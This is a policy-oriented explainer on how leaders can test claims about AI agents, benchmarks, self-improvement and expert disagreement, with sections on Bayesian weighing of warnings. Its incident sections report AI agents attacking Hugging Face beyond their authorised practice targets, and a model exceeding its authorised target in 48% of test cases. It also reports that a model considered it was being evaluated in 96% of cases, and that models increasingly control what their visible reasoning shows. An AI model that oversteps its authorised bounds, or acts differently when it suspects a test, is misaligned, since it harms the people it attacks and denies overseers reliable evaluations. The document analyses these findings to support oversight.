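*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. An effect this small is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue, but the exact figure deserves little confidence because it comes from a model of AI progress. The six weeks could also matter more than the postponement if Anthropic uses them to fix security problems. Holding back new products is probably a stronger costly signal than delaying training, since it could cost the company sales.

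OpenAI made a broader proposal that day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. They said they would rather never build superintelligence, in the usual sense of the word, than give up human control. The proposal required nothing of OpenAI at the time, because it would bind the company only if others agreed.

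OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable. He also argued that it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. California's legislators had faced the same difficulty with SB 1047's computing threshold.

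### Deadlines in December

On 3 December officials from the task force met the six companies and attached dates to the accord, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported:

| Layer of control | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of models | Announce a process by 31 December and have minimum standards in place by 31 January |
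| Internal team | Form it by 31 December |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December |
| Board committee | "Aim to" have it meet and review compliance by 31 January |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor, but the White House did not announce a penalty for missing a deadline. The dates also don't make the audits stricter. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and could replace one that was too critical. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but the law sets the standards for those audits and punishes false reports.

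### Had Trump changed his mind?

Trump's language softened between September, when he called the risk a hoax, and November, when he called it "not nearly as real as they talk", which concedes that there is some risk. He may have revised his view, but the settings also differed. In September he was reassuring a technology conference, and in November he was answering a journalist's questions after losing an election.

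Another reading fits more of the record. Trump may have believed all along that hacking by AI is a real problem and that AI taking over the world is a fantasy. His June order and much of the accord dealt with hacking, while his "hoax" remarks were about robots taking over. On this reading, the incidents gave him more reason to act on a danger he already accepted, and he never changed his mind about an AI takeover, the danger that worries Amodei. Vance's record looks similar, since Mythos alarmed him in April and he still distrusted the companies in September.

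His beliefs may have changed less than his public position did. In September he wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president, but by November he was willing to discuss safeguards with Democrats and with Xi. The incidents, the polls, Amodei's visit and the election defeat could each have contributed to the change. After the election he also offered to work with Democrats on immigration, so his openness on AI may have been part of a general attempt to get along with the new Congress.

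His policy changed less than either. The June order, the accord and the December deadlines are all voluntary, and by early December he had not backed any bill that would bind AI companies. The new Congress may send him such a bill in 2027. Signing a law with compulsory audits and penalties, over the objections of Sacks and Huang, would be much stronger evidence that he had changed his mind than anything he said in 2026.

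## How a non-specialist can test a claim about agents or self-improvement

President Trump seems to have formed his high opinion of the chatbot Grok from one easy prediction. In 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal mistook a forecast about biological weapons for one about superhuman AI. Both men could have avoided these mistakes without technical training. Leaders can seldom repeat a test of an AI system, but they can often find out what someone tested and compare it with what that person claims.

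### Comparing the claim with the test

*Validating Claims About AI*, a 2025 Stanford University policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. It helps to notice whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or an abstract quality, such as intelligence. A high score in arithmetic is a good reason to use a model as a calculator, but it is weak evidence that the model is intelligent.

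The brief's main example is GPQA, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that AI developers often cite. It has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and even experts with doctorates get only 65% of them right. Some developers have described a high score as graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues compare three claims that somebody might base on such a score:

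| Claim | Does a high GPQA score support it? |
|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Mostly |
| The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Not without more evidence, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions |
| The model has general reasoning ability | Largely not, because nobody has shown that the score predicts reasoning outside science |

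They call their own scoring subjective, and another careful reader might score the second claim higher. But a minister who knows that the questions were multiple choice and covered three subjects doesn't need a precise score to see that the test can't establish general reasoning.

A claim can go beyond the evidence and still be true, so this check can't show that a model lacks an ability. Karnofsky (2025) points out in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that new models have quickly falsified many prominent claims about what AI can't do, so leaders should put the same questions to sceptics. If an adviser says that agents can't do a job, the leader should ask which agents people have tried, and when.

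### What OpenAI's 46% measures

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, not how long the agent took.

OpenAI studied tasks that its researchers had chosen to give its agents, rather than a fixed test. In the September version of the analysis, it used an AI system to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and it excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. A reader should also check whether "success" means success without help, because in that report a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

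The November figures are good evidence that OpenAI's agents finish a growing share of the work its researchers delegate to them. But the company counted only delegated work, and researchers may keep the hardest tasks for themselves, so the figures don't show that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research.

Part of the rise may not come from better agents either. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such a change could affect the overall success rate because, by OpenAI's own figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks in March to 40%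 in October, the overall rate would rise from about 30% to about 47% without any improvement in the agents.

The bias can also hide some of the progress, because researchers may trust better agents with harder work, which lowers the success rate. A leader could ask OpenAI to run its March and October agents on the same set of tasks, which would remove the bias in either direction.

### Why this is not a closed loop

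In a closed loop, AI would have to handle every necessary step, including the ones at which OpenAI's agents usually fail. Besides the 25% success rate for that code, agents succeeded at launching training runs 35% of the time. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a success rate of 29% for building environments to train and test models. People have to do or repair the work when the agents fail.

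AI would also have to decide what to work on. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote up to August. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the researchers on the first stage of training credited people with all the central ideas they identified. Infobae reported that for GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models.

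People remained central at OpenAI, but the agents' role in producing ideas had grown within two months. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. The report is evidence that no closed loop existed in October 2026, but it gives a leader little basis for saying how far off one is.

Another number in the report is easy to misuse. OpenAI asked staff what they would trade to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical and measured how much staff valued the tool. Nobody tested whether a team that had lost 40% of its members could do the same work, so the answer doesn't show that AI can replace four in ten researchers, as a newspaper might claim.

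### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tries to measure progress by testing each model on the same tasks. It pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them, then gives the tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarizes each model's results as a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

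*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Wall Street investors as well as AI researchers study such figures, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, which adds that METR gets free computing credits from the big AI companies but no money.

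A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours, or that it can do every job that takes a person that long. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The human times also come from people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the project would often be faster, so a "two-hour task" may take that employee much less than two hours.

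Success half the time is also a low standard for most purposes. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A board considering whether to let an agent make payments should ask for the 80% figure, or a stricter one. METR doesn't report horizons at 99% success because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

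The estimates became less precise as models improved. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few harder ones to find its limit. In May 2026, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the estimates have more basic problems, because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a small, biased sample of people. These objections are stronger against a particular number of hours than against the trend. Unrealistic tasks could inflate every model's score, but they would not by themselves make each new model do better than the last.

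METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities useful for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The models did worse at tasks that need judgement. When METR had the models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave real tasks from its staff's work to six models, including the two that led its own capability index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

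In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's benchmark with figures from inside AI companies. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Much of this gap may come from how METR counts time. Naam notes that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap at OpenAI would shrink to about threefold, which would still matter to a minister who had taken the benchmark as a forecast for real work.

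### From faster research to runaway research

In a study inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier rate, and METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom made fully autonomous contributions.

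The study is better evidence than the impressions of Anthropic's employees, who in informal polls put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. METR gave those polls very little weight. But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The company said publishing it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but a legislator still has to take METR's word.

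Commentators drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong. Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, calculates that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually but doubts that it would keep accelerating, because each further gain may be harder to find.

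The three questions help here because people are making three separate claims: that AI speeds up research, that it can do the research without people, and that such research would keep accelerating. METR tested only the first, and even on that the evidence from different companies doesn't match closely. OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index rose by 16.4 points a year after August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, not twice as fast, although the periods differ.

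### Choosing between experts

A leader who understands the claim may still find that qualified people disagree about it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman identified five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, their credentials and standing with people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

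Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, but they can notice whether one expert answers another's objections. If a developer says its agents are safe because people can switch them off, a senator can ask what happens when nobody notices a problem for eight days. This method favors good debaters, and Goldman himself doubted that quick, smooth answers are a reliable sign of knowledge.

Track records are more useful when anybody can check the predictions. Most people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but they can check the prediction by looking up on the day. AI researchers make some predictions of this kind. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was much higher. That is a reason to allow a wider margin of error around his next forecast of research speed. It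 is little help in judging anyone's forecast of extinction, for which no track record exists.

Knowing a source's interests rarely settles a dispute about AI, because most people with inside knowledge of a frontier developer have worked for one. But it can help a leader decide what to check. A company selling agents may exaggerate how reliable they are, and a group raising money to prevent a catastrophe may exaggerate how close it is.

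Agreement among experts adds evidence only to the extent that they reached their views separately. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. Once one expert has endorsed a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

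Leaders often see several news reports that repeat a single source. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, Infobae and a Russian report all give the 46% figure, but none of them measured it, so a minister who read all three would still have only OpenAI's word for it. Experts who trained together, read the same essays and work in the same few offices are a less extreme case, because each may have thought hard about the question, but they could still share a mistake.

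### Why AI experts disagree about catastrophe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that people control, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn off a badly behaved one. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop drives such as self-preservation.

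Credentials don't show which group is right, because expertise in building AI differs from knowledge of the arguments about its dangers. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the argument that Stuart Russell put to the Senate, that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gather resources. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.)

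Respondents who knew less of the safety literature were less worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement with the arguments. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, which would produce the same pattern. The correlations were modest, and the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

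Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The percentages are therefore a rough guide at best. Field also gave each participant one of four short readings, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one ordinary news article on another subject. None produced a clear change in opinion, but only 87 people reached this part, so the study could have missed a small effect.

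Respondents agreed more about what to do, with 77% thinking technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. A leader who can't decide which group to believe can look for measures that both would accept. Both groups might well support better research, but a ban would probably divide them.

### Are the warnings marketing?

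Critics often say that AI companies' warnings are advertising. A leader can test this claim by considering what a company would do if it were true.

A company selling agents would have reason to publicise their power and keep quiet about their failures. OpenAI's conduct only partly fits this pattern. In September it published figures on its agents' growing use, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of new dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported. Together, these could serve as advertising. But in November the company also disclosed that its agents failed at three-quarters of one important kind of coding task, which does not help it sell them.

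Anthropic's removal of METR's best evidence also counts somewhat against the advertising theory, if that evidence would have made its models look impressive. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and a company doing that might also benefit from a dramatic conclusion whose evidence nobody can inspect. These cases fit more than one motive, since warnings are easy to issue and companies have reasons to issue them whether or not they are sincere.

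### How much a warning should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

New odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

In an example with invented numbers, a senator starts out thinking there is a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that a company head sincerely believes AI is dangerous. A sincere company head would have a 60% chance of issuing a public warning, and an insincere one a 30% chance. Because a sincere head is twice as likely to issue the warning, hearing it doubles the senator's odds to 2 to 3, or a 40% chance.

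Then the company does something expensive, such as cancelling a profitable product. A sincere head would do this with probability 0.3 and an insincere one with probability 0.03, so the odds rise tenfold, to 20 to 3. The act is stronger evidence than the warning, even though a sincere head is less likely to act than to warn, because the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

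| What the senator has seen | Odds of sincerity | Chance of sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| A warning | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| A warning and a costly act | 20 to 3 | 87% |
| A warning and no costly act | about 1 to 2 | 32% |

The last row shows that inaction is also evidence, but weaker. Most sincere heads in this example would not make the sacrifice either (0.7, against 0.97 for insincere ones), so not making it lowers the odds that a head is sincere by only about a quarter.

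Choosing the probabilities is hard for real acts. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, which an insincere researcher probably would not have done. Anthropic's six-week training delay is harder to interpret because a company can postpone training for ordinary reasons. If the probability that an insincere company would have done the same were 0.15 instead of 0.03, the delay would only double the odds of sincerity, as a warning does.

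Multiplying odds can also mislead when several pieces of evidence share a source. Five speeches that follow one communications plan are closer to one warning than to five, so a senator who doubled the odds after each speech would raise them too much, by a factor of 32.

A sincere expert can still be wrong about whether AI is dangerous. Suppose the senator is certain that an expert is sincere but, before hearing the warning, thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If such an expert would warn with probability 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.6 when it isn't, the warning multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the chance to about 14%. A resignation can therefore make the senator almost certain that a researcher is sincere without removing much doubt about the danger. To reduce that doubt, the senator needs evidence about AI systems.

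The method fails when people choose numbers to suit the conclusion they want. It is most useful for showing where people disagree. Two senators who react differently to the same announcement can each write down how likely an insincere company would have been to make it, then argue about their estimates.

### Questions to ask about an incident

Incidents are evidence about AI systems, but the same headline can describe very different events. A leader can learn a lot by finding out what people told the system to do, what limits it had, what harm actually occurred, who investigated, and whether the incident happened again.

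An agent's instructions help distinguish what it can do from what it is inclined to do. In Britain's test of Mythos Preview, people told the model to attack a network, so its success was evidence of what it could do. OpenAI's agents were told to attack practice targets but went on to attack Hugging Face, so that incident is also evidence of what agents may do unasked.

Knowing what limits were placed on an agent shows how far weak containment was to blame for an incident. An agent that misuses access it was given by mistake has shown less skill than one that defeats a well-built barrier. Leaders should also ask whether the developer had turned off safeguards that are included in the product on sale. If so, the incident may overstate the risk from that product, but not the risk inside the developer's laboratory or from someone who steals the model.

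To judge the harm, a leader should separate what happened from what could have happened. Near misses deserve attention, but a report should identify them as such. It also helps to check the first-hand account. The Russian report on OpenAI's November figures stated that Hugging Face's own agents had hacked its platform in July, which is wrong about both the culprit and the lesson.

An outside investigator is better than the developer alone, but some outsiders are more independent than others. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, also uses in its wider work access that OpenAI and other developers provide. These ties don't discredit its findings, but a leader should ask about them, and about who set the scope of an investigation and who could edit the report.

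A single incident may be a fluke, so it matters whether it recurs. After July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards it normally runs with, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests that developers can greatly reduce the behaviour, but OpenAI designed the test itself and announced the result in its advertisement for the new model.

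A score of 0% also means little without the number of trials. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by n. After 100 trials with no failures, that is 3%, so a developer that launched 10,000 agents on similar tasks could still see up to 300 of them act outside their bounds.

These questions work poorly when the developer holds all the records, and they can't reveal incidents that nobody noticed.

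### When a model suspects that it is being tested

Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way elsewhere, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

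Bayes' rule shows how much weaker the evidence from a test could become if a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a sound model always passes a certain test, while a faulty one passes 10% of the time when it takes the situation for real. If the faulty model never suspects a test, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is sound by ten. If it suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes about 96.4% of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.04.

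That is the worst case. A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does, and the 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 hid anything. If suspicion made no difference to behaviour, a pass would be as informative as before, but a leader can't tell from the pass rate alone whether it made a difference. But if a model misbehaves even though it suspects a test, the leader has good reason to worry.

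Researchers have often relied on models' written reasoning to understand their behaviour, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face attack. The institute found that this reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute said other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. So when a developer reports that its model passed every safety test, a leader should ask how often the model suspected it was being tested, how the developer knows, and whether the model behaved as well in ordinary use. Records of ordinary use are also limited, because rare but serious failures may not have happened yet.

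### Has anyone shown that these methods help leaders?

Salaudeen and colleagues explain their three questions and apply them to GPQA, but they don't report a trial in which policymakers used the questions. Goldman makes a philosophical argument and doesn't report an experiment. Field ran an experiment, but gave experts short arguments about danger instead of teaching anyone how to weigh evidence. None of these works shows that training in such methods improves a leader's judgement.

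A checklist may not be enough. When Danish politicians received more evidence, their existing views had more influence on how they read it. A politician could likewise apply the three questions only to unwelcome claims. Training could also make legislators suspicious of everything, including accurate warnings.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by teaching the methods to a randomly chosen half of a group of legislative staff, then showing everyone the same claims about AI, some well supported and some not. The training would have worked if the trained staff were better than the others at telling the two apart, not if they merely believed fewer claims. A follow-up some months later, with new claims and no reminder, would show whether they still used the methods.
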